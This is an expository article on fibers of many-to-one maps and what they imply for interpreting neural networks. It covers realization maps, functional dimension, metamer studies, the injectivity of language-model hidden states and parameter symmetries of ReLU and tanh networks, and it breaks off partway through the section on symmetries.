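# Fibers of many-to-one maps and what they mean for explaining trained neural networks

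## What is a fiber, and what is an observation map?

In mathematics, the fiber of a map over a given output is the set of all inputs that the map sends to that output. Squaring sends both 3 and −3 to 9, so its fiber over 9 is {3, −3}. Someone who knows only that the square is 9 cannot tell which of the two was the original number. The same problem arises on a much larger scale with trained neural networks, because many different choices of a network's internal numbers produce exactly the same function, and many more produce the same test score. Someone who sees only the function, or only the score, can narrow the internal numbers down to a fiber but no further. This matters for interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs, because an explanation may hold for some members of a fiber and fail for others.

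A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers in it. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear rule. In a ReLU network, short for rectified linear unit, the rule keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. Neurons sit in layers, each layer feeding the next. Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022), in *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks*, use a very small example with one input x, two neurons in the middle and one at the end. In slightly different letters, it computes

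f(x) = ReLU( v₁·ReLU(w₁x + b₁) + v₂·ReLU(w₂x + b₂) + g ).

Seven numbers determine this function. We call all of them weights, including the biases. A choice of values for all seven is a weight setting, written θ. Training searches the space of weight settings for one whose function fits a set of examples.

If b₂ = −1 and the other six numbers are 1, the output is 1 for every x up to −1, rises with slope 1 until x = 1, and rises with slope 2 after that. Doubling w₁ and b₁ and halving v₁ leaves f unchanged, because the first middle neuron's output doubles and the last neuron gives it half the weight. Any positive factor works in place of 2, so infinitely many weight settings compute this function.

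### Maps and their fibers

A map assigns exactly one output to each input. It is one-to-one if different inputs always have different outputs, as with doubling a number, and many-to-one if at least two inputs share an output, as with squaring. The fiber, or preimage, of an output y under a map F is the set of all inputs x with F(x) = y. It is written F⁻¹(y), even when F has no inverse, and it may have one member, two, or infinitely many. If F never produces y, as with −4 when squaring real numbers, the preimage is empty. Empty preimages are usually left out when counting fibers.

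The fibers of any map divide its inputs into classes that do not overlap. Each input x belongs to the fiber over F(x) and to no other, because a map gives each input only one output. For example, the fibers of the map (x, y) ↦ x + y are parallel lines that together fill the plane, and the fiber over 5 is the line x + y = 5. Each output that the map reaches has its own fiber, so someone who learns the output learns which fiber contains the input and nothing more about it.

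### Observation maps

An observation map O takes a neural network's weight setting θ as its input, not the network's own input x, and returns whatever someone observes of the network with those weights. From an observation y alone, we can tell only that the weights lie in the fiber O⁻¹(y). We can therefore determine another property of the network from y only if that property is the same throughout the fiber.

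The term "observation map" comes from statistics. Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, start from a set of all the objects relevant to a problem and define two maps on it. The "observation mapping" gives what the investigator knows, and the "estimand mapping" gives what the investigator wants to learn. This distinction is also useful for neural networks, because people usually want to learn about some feature of how a network works and rarely about the weights themselves.

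The most important observation map is the realization map, which sends θ to the function the network computes, meaning its output on every possible input. Grillo and Montúfar (2026) define it this way in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* and note that it is generally not one-to-one. The rescaling above is one reason, and reordering the neurons within a layer is another.

Different literatures use different names for the same objects. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) calls the realization map the "parameter-function map". *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) calls a fiber of that map a "neutral space", borrowing the phrase from evolutionary biology, where a neutral set is the set of all genotypes that produce one phenotype. *A Mathematical Theory of Interpretation* (Reynolds,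 2026) uses the terms "readout map" and "readout fibers". *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) uses "parameter-function map" for a different map, because it always takes the "function" to be the network's outputs on some dataset. Two networks with the same function in that sense can behave differently on every input outside the dataset.

### From weights to a single score

An evaluation normally discards information in stages. The weights determine a function. The function, applied to a fixed list of test inputs, gives a list of predictions, and a comparison of the predictions with the correct answers gives an accuracy. In symbols:

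weights → function → predictions on the test set → accuracy.

Each stage depends only on the result of the one before it. For example, once we know the predictions, we can compute the accuracy without looking at the weights again.

Suppose one observation map O₁ records more detail than another, O₂, in the sense that O₂(θ) = h(O₁(θ)) for some map h. If two weight settings agree under O₁, applying h shows that they also agree under O₂, so each fiber of O₁ lies inside a single fiber of O₂. Since the fibers of O₁ cover all of weight space, the fiber of O₂ over z is the union of the fibers of O₁ over every y with h(y) = z. Moving down the chain to a less detailed map can therefore merge fibers but never split them. Honavar, Keshri and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Beyond Parameter Space*, prove a special case in two lines. If two weight settings induce the same predictive behaviour, they incur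 the same loss (the penalty for a wrong or uncertain prediction) on every example, and hence the same average loss.

The first two steps of the chain lose information for different reasons. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* (2026), a doctoral thesis from the Technical University of Denmark, draws the distinction in a footnote. Weight settings with the same function arise from symmetries such as rescaling and reordering. Weight settings with the same outputs on finitely many inputs arise in any overparametrized model (roughly, one with more weights than the data can determine), so a network with no symmetries could still have large fibers over its test predictions.

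The last step maps predictions to accuracy. On a test of ten yes/no items, it maps 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists of predictions to only eleven possible scores. One list scores 100%. Ten lists score 90%, one for each item that could be wrong, and 252 score 50%, one for each choice of five wrong items. The accuracy fiber over 50% is therefore the union of up to 252 prediction fibers, while the fiber over 90% is the union of at most 10.

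These counts are upper limits because a particular network may be unable to produce some of the lists. For example, a model with one numerical input might answer yes when ax + b is positive. If it is tested at ten different points on a line, its answers can switch between yes and no at most once along the line, so it can produce only 20 of the 1,024 lists. If the correct answers are no for the five smallest inputs and yes for the five largest, only two of those 20 lists score 90% and two score 50%. The counts also don't measure how much of weight space produces each list, which may be a large region for one list and a tiny one for another.

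Some observations do not belong to this chain. Reading off one weight is also an observation map, but two parameter settings can give the same function and different values of that weight, so the fibers of this map are not unions of fibers of the realization map. The union argument covers only observations that the function determines.

### A network with two weights

The smallest example that shows the geometry is f(x) = abx, a network of two linear neurons in a row, the first multiplying by a and the second by b. Weight space is the plane of pairs (a, b). The graph of f is a line through the origin with slope ab, so the realization map can be written as (a, b) ↦ ab.

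Over a slope c other than 0, the fiber is the hyperbola ab = c. For c = 6, it contains (2, 3), (1, 6) and (−2, −3), among other pairs. It has two branches, one with both weights positive and one with both negative. No path inside the fiber joins them, because a would have to pass through 0. Disconnected fibers also occur in ReLU networks. Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues work out the fiber over the function |x| for the seven-weight network above and find two pieces. In one piece, the first middle neuron handles positive x and the second handles negative x, and in the other these roles are swapped.

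The fiber over slope 0 has a different shape. The product ab is zero when a = 0 or b = 0, so the fiber is the two coordinate axes, which cross at the origin.

This example illustrates the whole chain. The network answers yes when f(x) is positive and no otherwise. We test it at x = −1 and x = 1, and the correct answer is yes for both. With a = 2 and b = 3, the network gets one of the two right.

| Observation | Result for a = 2, b = 3 | Fiber over that result |
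|---|---|---|
| Function | 6x | the hyperbola ab = 6 |
| Predictions at −1 and 1 | no, yes | all pairs with ab > 0 |
| Accuracy | 50% | all pairs with ab ≠ 0 |

The second fiber is a union of hyperbolas, one for each positive slope. The third adds the hyperbolas for negative slopes, whose networks answer yes and then no and also get one item right. It leaves out only the networks on the two axes, which output 0 everywhere, answer no twice and score 0%. An observer who knows the function can confine the weights to a curve, but one who knows only the accuracy can rule out almost no weights.

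### The dimension rule

The hyperbola is a one-dimensional fiber in a two-dimensional weight space, and a general rule gives that number without drawing anything. The derivative of an observation map at θ is a table of numbers with one column for each weight and one row for each number observed. Each entry tells how fast that observed number changes as that weight changes. The rank of the table is the number of independent directions in which small changes of the weights alter the observation to first order, meaning at a rate proportional to the size of the change. In the remaining directions the observation stands still, again to first order. Hence the rule:

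dimension of the fiber near θ = number of weights − rank of the derivative at θ.

The derivative of the map (a, b) ↦ ab is the row (b, a), which has rank 1 unless both weights are 0. Near any point where the rank is 1, the fiber has dimension 2 − 1 = 1, so it is a curve. This covers every point on the hyperbolas and the two axes except the origin.

For the realization map of a larger network, the observed object is an entire function, and no finite table has a row for every possible input. Grigsby and colleagues therefore evaluate the network on a finite set of inputs and take the rank of the derivative of those outputs. They define the functional dimension at θ as the largest rank that any finite set of inputs can give. In the seven-weight example with b₂ negative and the other six numbers positive, the functional dimension is 5. This matches the graph, where five numbers describe the function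 completely: the positions of its two bends, its two nonzero slopes and its height on the left. The fiber near θ has dimension 7 − 5 = 2, and its two directions are the separate rescalings of the two middle neurons. Observing the outputs only at x = −2, 0 and 2, one point on each straight piece of the particular function described earlier, gives three numbers. The rank is then 3, and the fiber grows to dimension 4.

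Grigsby and colleagues give a second case, in which w₁, b₁, b₂, v₁ and g are negative and w₂ and v₂ are positive. The function is now 0 up to a single bend and rises in a straight line after it, so two numbers describe it and the fiber has dimension 5. The first middle neuron is active only where the final ReLU already cuts the output to zero, so small changes to its three numbers don't change the function, which gives three free directions. The other four numbers have to preserve one slope and one bend, which leaves two more. Two networks of identical design can therefore have fibers of quite different dimension.

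Grillo and Montúfar prove that the largest functional dimension a ReLU network design can reach is the number of weights minus the number of hidden neurons, provided that the input and every hidden layer (the layers between input and output) have at least two units. Nearly all ReLU networks meet this condition. Even where a network attains this maximum, knowing its function exactly still leaves the weights free to vary in one direction for each hidden neuron. For example, a network with two inputs, one hidden layer of 100 neurons and one output has 401 weights, so its largest functional dimension is 301. Where it attains that value, the fiber has dimension 100.

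### Where the rule fails

Where the two axes cross, at a = b = 0, the derivative (b, a) is (0, 0) and has rank 0. The fiber is still a pair of lines, with dimension 1, but the rule gives 2 − 0 = 2, the dimension of a whole patch of the plane. Changing only a or only b leaves the slope at 0, but changing both to 0.1 makes the slope 0.01. The derivative does not capture this effect because it includes only first-order effects, and this one is a product of two small changes.

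For smooth maps, the number of weights minus the rank is an upper limit on the dimension of the fiber. It is guaranteed to equal the dimension where the rank is the same at all nearby weight settings. That guarantee doesn't cover the origin, where the rank drops from 1 to 0. The fiber also isn't a smooth curve there, because two lines cross and no single direction runs along both. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. According to Watanabe (2012), in *Stochastic complexity of Bayesian networks*, singularities are typical of models in which different weight settings give the same result, including multi-layer neural networks. If such a model can match the true distribution behind the data, the set of weight settings that match it generally contains many singularities, so they are not peculiar to the toy model.

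The rank can also vary along one fiber without a visible feature such as a crossing. Grigsby and colleagues give two settings of the seven-weight network that both compute max(0, x + 1). The functional dimension is at least 4 at one setting and 2 at the other. A rank computed at the trained weights describes the fiber near those weights but may not describe the rest of it.

In a ReLU network, the derivative may not exist. For example, a single neuron max(0, ax + b) with a = b = 0 outputs 0. Raising b slightly raises the output by the same amount, but lowering b changes nothing, so there is no single rate of change to enter in the table. Grigsby and colleagues show that the weight settings where the derivative does not exist for any input occupy zero volume in weight space.

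### Approximate fibers

An ordinary fiber requires observations to agree exactly, but computers round their numbers, and two networks whose outputs differ in the sixth decimal place are the same for most purposes. An approximate fiber allows small differences. Given a distance between observations and a tolerance ε, the approximate fiber over y is the set of all weight settings whose observation lies within ε of y. When ε = 0, it is the ordinary fiber.

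The definition of an approximate fiber includes a measure of distance, which has to suit the observation. For accuracies, the difference in percentage points works. On the ten-item test, a tolerance of ten points around 90% admits scores of 80%, 90% and 100%, which increases the number of prediction lists from 10 to 45 + 10 + 1 = 56. For functions, one natural choice is the largest gap between the two outputs over some range of inputs. With f(x) = a·b·x and inputs between −1 and 1, the largest gap between abx and cx is |ab − c|, so the approximate fiber is a band around the hyperbola. If the range is the whole number line, the gap between two functions with different slopes has no upper limit, so every approximate fiber is the same as the exact one.

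Approximate fibers can overlap, so they do not divide weight space into separate classes. With a tolerance of 0.05, a network of slope 6.04 lies in the approximate fibers over both slope 6 and slope 6.08, although those two slopes differ by more than the tolerance. Being within ε of each other, unlike being equal, is not transitive.

Approximate fibers also tend to have the full dimension of weight space. The band around ab = 6 is two-dimensional for any tolerance ε > 0, so dimension no longer distinguishes a large approximate fiber from a small one, and we have to compare their volumes instead. By volume, the crossing lines count for more than their dimension suggests, because within any fixed square centred on the origin, the band around slope 0 covers more area than a band of equal tolerance around any other slope.

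## Why are many-to-one maps the norm in machine learning?

A map has to be many-to-one when it has more possible inputs than possible outputs, and most maps in machine learning do. A network's weights contain far more detail than its test score, and a photograph contains far more than the name of the object in it. When quantities vary continuously, counting them is not enough, but comparing dimensions leads to much the same conclusion. Regardless of size, a classifier, meaning a network that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, is useful only if it ignores many of the differences between inputs.

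### Counting weight settings and images

Computers store each weight in a fixed number of bits, so a network with a million 16-bit weights has 2^16,000,000 possible weight settings, or about 10^4,816,480. Suppose we test the network on 10,000 images and it has to put each one into one of ten classes. Only 10^10,000 different lists of answers are possible, which gives an average of about 10^4,806,480 weight settings per list. The settings are not evenly distributed in practice, but by the pigeonhole principle at least one list must have that many or more.

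A longer test would not make the map one-to-one. The possible lists of answers would outnumber the weight settings only after about 4.8 million images, and even then, reordering or rescaling neurons would change the weights without changing any answer.

The same counting argument applies to a network's inputs. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, uses greyscale images of 28 × 28 pixels with 256 brightness levels per pixel. There are 256^784 possible images in this format, or about 10^1,888. A digit classifier gives each one of ten labels, so at least one label covers 10^1,887 images or more. Nearly all of these images would look like static to a person.

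The pigeonhole principle guarantees only that at least one fiber is large. A digit classifier could still output "7" for a single image and "3" for all the rest. The principle also doesn't imply that the images in a fiber have anything in common.

### Comparing dimensions

Mathematical treatments usually let weights and pixel values be any real numbers. There are then infinitely many inputs and outputs, so counting alone doesn't show that a map must be many-to-one. A line has as many points as a plane, so one-to-one maps from the plane to the line exist, but they are all discontinuous. Invariance of domain, a theorem of topology, rules out any continuous one-to-one map from a higher-dimensional space into a lower-dimensional one.

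The outputs of common neural networks, including ReLU networks, vary continuously with both the input and the weights. A digit classifier turns 784 pixel values into ten scores, one per class, so some different images must get exactly the same ten scores. Likewise, if a network has a million weights and one output, and we observe that output at 10,000 inputs, some different weight settings must produce the same 10,000 outputs.

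The dimension rule gives the size of such fibers. The derivative of ten scores has rank at most 10, so wherever the rule applies, the fiber of images with the same scores has dimension at least 774. For a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels and a classifier with 1,000 classes, the dimension is at least 150,528 − 1,000 = 149,528, so the photograph can change in at least that many independent directions without altering any score. But the rule applies only where the rank is the same at all nearby points, and nothing so far guarantees that.

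### Cooper's theorem

For weights, Cooper (2018) showed in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* that the rank is usually as large as it can be. If a network has N weights and trains on n data points, with N greater than n, the weight settings that fit the training set exactly generically form a smooth set of dimension N − n. With a million weights and 10,000 data points, that dimension is 990,000.

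The theorem assumes that the training inputs are all different and that each has a single number as its label. It also assumes that the network's output varies smoothly with the weights, which is normally true if the activation function is smooth. The loss is the sum of the squared errors, but the sum of absolute errors also works because it is zero at the same weight settings. "Generically" means that the result may require an arbitrarily small change to the training labels. The set of weight settings with zero loss can also be empty under the theorem.

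The proof treats the training set as an observation. Let H be the map that sends a weight setting to its list of n errors, one per data point. The loss is zero exactly when every error is zero, so the weight settings that fit the data form the fiber of H over the list (0, …, 0). Each of the n conditions should remove one dimension from weight space, and this can fail only if the derivative of H has rank below n somewhere on the fiber. By Sard's theorem, the error lists whose fibers contain such a point have zero volume among all possible lists. There is therefore a list r, as close to zero as we like, whose fiber contains no such point. If we add r to the labels, the fiber over r becomes the new set of exact fits, and the dimension count holds for it.

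The two-weight network f(x) = abx shows why each condition is needed. The weights that exactly fit the single point x = 1 with label 6 form the hyperbola ab = 6, which has dimension 2 − 1 = 1. If the label is 0, they form the two coordinate axes, which are not a smooth set because they cross. Changing the label to 0.001 gives a smooth hyperbola. If the data point is x = 0 with label 1, no weights fit it, because the output at 0 is always 0.

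Cooper also proves that a layered network can fit the data exactly if its last hidden layer has at least n neurons and its neurons apply a smooth rule that is zero for negative sums and increases for positive ones. The construction projects the inputs onto a line so that no two coincide, and gives each data point a neuron that switches on just before that point. The first point then activates one neuron, the second activates two, and so on, so the output weights can be worked out one at a time. Few real networks have a layer that wide. In a later paper, *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020), Cooper expects exact fits to exist with much narrower layers, but does not prove it. If each data point has several outputs, each output is a separate condition, so ten outputs per point would reduce the dimension in the example above from 990,000 to 900,000.

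The theorem describes smaller regression networks best. It does not cover ReLU networks, because ReLU is not smooth, although the topological argument still shows that some of their weight settings must agree. Most classifiers and language models train with cross-entropy, a loss that grows as the probability given to the correct answer falls. This loss reaches zero only when that probability is exactly 1, which no finite weights achieve, so no exact fit exists. Large language models also commonly train on more words than they have weights, which breaks the condition that N exceeds n. The theorem is still used as a mathematical tool, and *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) mentions it as a way to extend that paper's bounds to networks with smooth activations.

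### Discarding differences on purpose

A digit classifier should output "7" for a seven whether the stroke is thick or thin, upright or slanted. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) call a change to an input a "nuisance" perturbation if it preserves the correct label and a "semantic" one if it changes the label. An ideal classifier would merge inputs that differ only in nuisances and keep all others apart, so its fibers would be the classes. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) calls the set of inputs that a classifier puts in one class a "class space", and *A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks* (2025) describes this merging as gluing different pieces of the input space together.

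Many standard operations inside a network merge values:

| Operation | Two different inputs | Shared output |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | −1 and −3 | 0 |
| Max pooling | (1, 5, 2, 0) and (5, 5, 5, 5) | 5 |
| Average pooling | (1, 5, 2, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) | 2 |
| Softmax | (2, 1, 0) and (5, 4, 3) | (0.67, 0.24, 0.09) |
| Choice of the top class | (0.67, 0.24, 0.09) and (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) | class 1 |

Pooling summarises a group of neighbouring values by their maximum or average, which makes a network less sensitive to the exact position of a feature in an image. Softmax turns a classifier's raw scores (logits) into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Adding the same number to every logit multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division, so each fiber of softmax is a line. Choosing the top class merges far more inputs,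 because every list of probabilities whose largest entry comes first gives the same answer.

Once a layer maps two inputs to the same output, no later layer can separate them. However, a layer built from many-to-one parts is not always many-to-one. Suppose one ReLU neuron receives x and another receives −x. For x = 3 they output (3, 0), and for x = −3 they output (0, 3). Each neuron maps half the number line to 0, but the pair of outputs determines x. Whether a whole network is many-to-one therefore depends on how its parts are combined.

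Deliberate choice explains less of why maps from weights are many-to-one. People do choose accuracy and loss because these depend only on a network's outputs, so people can use one score to compare networks of quite different designs.

### What the fibers of image networks contain

To find out whether trained networks discard the right differences, someone has to look at members of a fiber and judge whether they belong together. Jacobsen and his colleagues did this by building a network that could run backwards. Its final layer has as many numbers as the input image. A fixed group of them serves as the logits, and the classifier ignores the rest. The team combined the logits from one image with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network in reverse. The resulting image has exactly the same logits as the first image, so it lies in the first image's fiber.

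The resulting images looked like the second image. On both MNIST and ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Jacobsen and colleagues could combine almost any visible content with almost any set of logits. The network was otherwise an ordinary classifier. It misclassified 29.5% of ImageNet's validation images, compared with 28.7% for VGG19 and 24.7% for ResNet50, two standard designs of the time. The researchers then searched for images with approximately matching logits in ResNet152, which has no exact inverse, and found the same failure.

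They argue that cross-entropy training rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label, but not for using the rest. To test this, they added a single pixel to each MNIST training image, in a position that identified the digit. A ResNet and the reversible network both learned the training set without error. When the pixel was removed at test time, the ResNet got 73.8% of the images wrong and the reversible network 57.1%. They then added a term to the loss that penalised any information about the label in the numbers the classifier did not use. The reversible network's error fell to 34.7%, which is still high but supports their explanation.

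A search that aims for the logits of one image and the appearance of another is designed to find failures. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) searched for members of a fiber without aiming for a particular appearance. The term "metamer" comes from the study of perception, where it means physically different stimuli that observers cannot tell apart. A model metamer is a stimulus that produces nearly the same activations as a natural image or sound at some stage of a network.

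To make a metamer, the researchers recorded the activations that a natural image produced at the chosen stage. They then started from random noise and adjusted it step by step, with the weights fixed, until its activations matched. Stimuli that match at one stage also match at all later stages. The researchers kept a metamer only if three measures of its similarity to the original were far higher than for random pairs of natural stimuli and the network gave both the same label. People then tried to recognise the metamers by sorting images into 16 categories or identifying a spoken word from a list of 793.

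For all ten standard vision networks in the first experiments, people recognised metamers from early stages fairly well and metamers from the last stages at close to chance. Many late-stage metamers looked like static, although the networks classified them as reliably as the original photographs. Two speech networks showed the same pattern. Four networks trained on unlabelled images did too, which suggests that labels are not the cause. Training on images with altered textures, meant to make networks rely more on shape, did not change the pattern.

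Other networks mostly failed to recognise late-stage metamers from a standard ResNet50. Across all the networks, the metamers that people could recognise were largely the ones that other networks could recognise. This suggests that much of the merging was specific to the individual network, because networks trained on the same task would have merged the same images if the task had determined which differences to discard. Two networks with similar accuracy can therefore divide the space of images into quite different fibers.

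The search finds only approximate matches, so metamers belong to approximate fibers, and it isn't guaranteed to sample a fiber evenly. Feather and colleagues also point out that a network that discards nothing would pass the test easily, since every metamer would be the original image. But uneven sampling cannot explain away the failures, because the unrecognisable images produce the matching activations however the search found them.

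Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to mislead it, made metamers considerably easier to recognise, though never as easy as natural images. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, found that networks made robust to small alterations became more vulnerable to changes that alter the correct label but not the network's answer. Both results can hold because Jacobsen searched close to a natural image for small changes that matter to a person, whereas Feather's team began with noise and matched all the activations at a stage. Adversarial training can make the distant members of a fiber look more natural while still merging nearby images that the network should separate.

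Both lines of work used networks that are now old, but later studies have found the same mismatch. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirmed that late-stage metamers of single networks remain unrecognisable, and then searched for images that match the activations of several networks at once. Such an image must lie in the fibers of all of them, which excludes images that only one network merges with the original. The images became easier to recognise, as the transfer results suggested. Architecture still mattered, because groups of robust transformers (a network design discussed below) could produce natural-looking images that people failed to recognise. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) applies the method to networks that process graphs instead of images. *MAME* uses people's perceptual judgments to guide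 the search through several dimensions of variation.

### Do language models merge prompts?

Language models also seem to be full of many-to-one operations. A language model reads a prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Most current models are transformers, in which an operation called attention lets each position use information from the tokens before it. The model computes a list of numbers at each position, called a hidden state, and uses the last one to predict the next token. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless gives a mathematical argument that two different prompts almost surely produce different last hidden states. "Injective" means one-to-one.

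The theorem covers transformers in which each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, the standard design for generating text. The vocabulary and the maximum prompt length must be finite. Every operation must be real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness that holds for common activation functions such as GELU and tanh but not for ReLU. The initial weights must be drawn from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and training must take finitely many gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

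The proof fixes two prompts and defines D(θ) as the squared distance between their last hidden states when the weights are θ. D is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. To rule out the first case, the authors need only one weight setting where D is not zero. If the prompts end in different tokens or at different positions, the authors switch off everything except the part that records the final token and its position. If the prompts differ only earlier, they set an attention mechanism to copy the first differing token into the last hidden state. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the weight settings that give any pair the same last hidden state also have no volume, and a random initialization avoids them with probability one.

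The probability that training moves the weights into one of these exceptional places, and so causes a collision, remains zero after any finite number of steps. The paper shows that a gradient step can stretch and bend weight space but cannot squash a region with volume into a set without any, except on a set of weight settings that itself has no volume. Someone can still create a collision deliberately, for example by giving two tokens identical internal codes, so that swapping one for the other changes nothing.

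A transformer can be one-to-one on token sequences even though its parts merge some inputs. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that transformers are not invertible on arbitrary continuous inputs, but treats them as invertible when the inputs are restricted to tokens. Token sequences are isolated points in a continuous space, and a map can merge long curves in that space while still sending each token sequence to a different output. For example, the map (x, y) ↦ x + πy merges whole lines in the plane into single values, but it never merges two points with whole-number coordinates.

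The researchers also searched for collisions, which they defined as two hidden states within 0.000001 of each other. They took 100,000 prompts from four collections of text and code, compared about 5 billion pairs in each of six models, and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 apart after the last. In a harsher test on two small models, they took ten prompts whose hidden states were unusually close together and extended each prompt with every token in the vocabulary. They again found no collisions in more than 343 billion comparisons per model.

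They then recovered prompts from the hidden states at every position of one layer. Their algorithm works from left to right, trying tokens until one reproduces the observed state. It reconstructed all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens in GPT-2 Small without error, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. Recovery from the last state alone should be possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise treats the input as unique and computing it efficiently as the remaining difficulty.

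### Exact arithmetic and rounding

The theorem excludes only exact ties, which is a weaker guarantee than it may sound. By the same reasoning, a simple digit classifier with tanh neurons and random weights would, in exact arithmetic, almost surely give each of the 10^1,888 possible images a different set of ten scores. But if a computer stores each score in 32 bits, there are at most about 10^96 combinations of ten scores, so nearly every image must share its scores with others once rounding removes the small differences between them.

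The same limit applies to language models when prompts are long. A realistic model might have a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a last hidden state of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each. The state can take at most about 10^19,728 values, but there are about 10^20,429 prompts of exactly 4,000 tokens, so some of these prompts must share a last hidden state, whatever the weights are. This does not contradict the theorem, which assumes real numbers with unlimited precision. A sample of 100,000 prompts would be very unlikely to contain two that share a state.

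von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, measures how much rounding a model can tolerate. The margin m is the smallest distance between the hidden states of any two prompts in a given set. If rounding moves every state by less than m/2, no two of them can meet, and beyond that distance some disturbance exists that merges a pair. Rounding each of d coordinates to the nearest multiple of a step δ moves a state by at most √d·δ/2, so a step smaller than m/√d is safe. The margin refers to one finite set of prompts and generally shrinks as the set grows.

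In tests on Llama 3 and Qwen models with a corpus of 100,000 texts, von Strauss found no collisions at normal precision or when rounding the hidden states to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits produced a modest number, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues had found none in models with 4-bit weights, but rounding hidden states merges values directly, while rounding weights only produces a different network. Von Strauss also found that the hardest pairs of prompts moved closer together as prompts grew longer. The proof that training preserves injectivity does not cover training in low precision or with hard limits on the size of weights or gradients, which are common in practice.

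For most purposes, then, a language model's hidden states identify the prompt, at least for prompts of moderate length and without severe rounding. Failing to read a fact about the prompt from the last hidden state does not show that the model discarded it, and finding the fact there does not show that the model uses it. The result concerns only the fibers of the map from prompts to hidden states for fixed weights, so it does not narrow down the weights.

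### Why the emitted text can still be many-to-one

A user normally sees a language model's text but not its hidden states. To produce a token, the model converts its last hidden state into one logit per vocabulary entry, applies softmax and selects a token. If it always selects the most probable one, many different hidden states lead to the same choice, just as many images lead to the label "7". For example, two differently phrased requests for the capital of France in one word can both produce "Paris" from different hidden states.

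When replies are shorter than prompts, some prompts must share a reply. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion two-token prompts but only 50,000 one-token replies, so at least 50,000 prompts must share some reply. Longer replies can separate more prompts, because two replies that begin alike may differ later, but a model need not produce a long reply when a short one is enough.

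Many systems sample the next token from the probabilities. One prompt can then lead to several replies, so the text is no longer a function of the prompt alone, and different prompts can still produce the same reply. *PTP* (2026), which trains a model to reconstruct prompts from replies, accordingly defines its task as finding some prompt in a given reply's preimage. By this definition, a successful reconstruction need not be the prompt the user wrote.

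Many replies together reveal much more about a prompt than one does, because they show which replies the prompt makes likely. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) argues that a data set generated by a model under a particular prompt should, in theory, encode that prompt. The paper tests this by searching for text that has roughly the same effect on a model as training on the data would, and it approximately recovers the original prompts. But the recovered text sometimes contained invented details, and it may capture only the strongest effects of a data set.

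## Which weight settings compute exactly the same function?

Reordering the neurons of a layer and rescaling a ReLU neuron are parameter symmetries, changes to the weights that leave the function unchanged. Applying them to a weight setting produces other members of its fiber under the realization map, but the fiber may also contain members they don't produce. A ReLU weight setting is identifiable if reordering and rescaling produce its whole fiber, and otherwise it has hidden symmetries. Almost all ReLU networks with one hidden layer are identifiable. Deeper ones may or may not be, and two papers from 2026 explain much of what determines which are.

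### Reordering, rescaling and sign flips

Take one hidden layer of n neurons with activation function φ, followed by a linear output layer:

f(x) = v₁φ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + vₙφ(wₙ·x + bₙ) + g.

Here wᵢ lists the weights into neuron i, bᵢ is its bias, vᵢ lists the weights out of it, and g is the output bias. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so we can put the n neurons in any of n! orders without changing the function, provided each neuron keeps its own w, b and v. The same holds within every hidden layer of a deeper network.

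Other symmetries depend on φ. Here [z]₊ means ReLU(z). If λ is positive, then [λz]₊ = λ[z]₊, so multiplying wᵢ and bᵢ by λ and dividing vᵢ by λ leaves the sum unchanged. A negative λ doesn't work, because [−3]₊ is 0 while −[3]₊ is −3. Rescaling doesn't work for tanh, an S-shaped activation function with values between −1 and 1, because doubling z does not double tanh(z). But tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so flipping the signs of wᵢ, bᵢ and vᵢ together leaves the sum unchanged. Rescaling gives a continuous family of equivalent settings, but a sign flip gives only one alternative per neuron, so sign flips and reorderings together give a layer of n tanh neurons 2ⁿ·n! equivalent versions.

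A tanh network with one hidden layer is minimal if no network with fewer hidden neurons computes the same function. Sussmann (1992), in *Uniqueness of the weights for minimal feedforward nets with a given input-output map*, showed that two such minimal networks compute the same function only if they differ by reordering hidden neurons and sign flips. Fefferman (1994), in *Reconstructing a neural net from its output*, showed that under certain conditions on the weights, the function computed by a deeper tanh network determines the number of layers and neurons, as well as the weights up to reordering and sign flips.

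For networks with one input and one hidden layer, there is a short argument using complex numbers. If x may be complex, tanh(wx + b) becomes infinite at points with real part −b/w, at distances π/(2|w|), 3π/(2|w|), 5π/(2|w|) and so on from the real line. Among neurons with the same −b/w, the one with the largest |w| has an infinite point closer to the real line than any of the others, so no other neuron can cancel it. The position of that point gives |w| and b/w, and the growth of the function near it gives v/w. These determine w, b and v up to the sign flip, which negates all three. We can then subtract this neuron and repeat the argument with the rest.

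ReLU functions have no such points. They consist of linear pieces, so all the information about individual neurons is in the places where the pieces meet.

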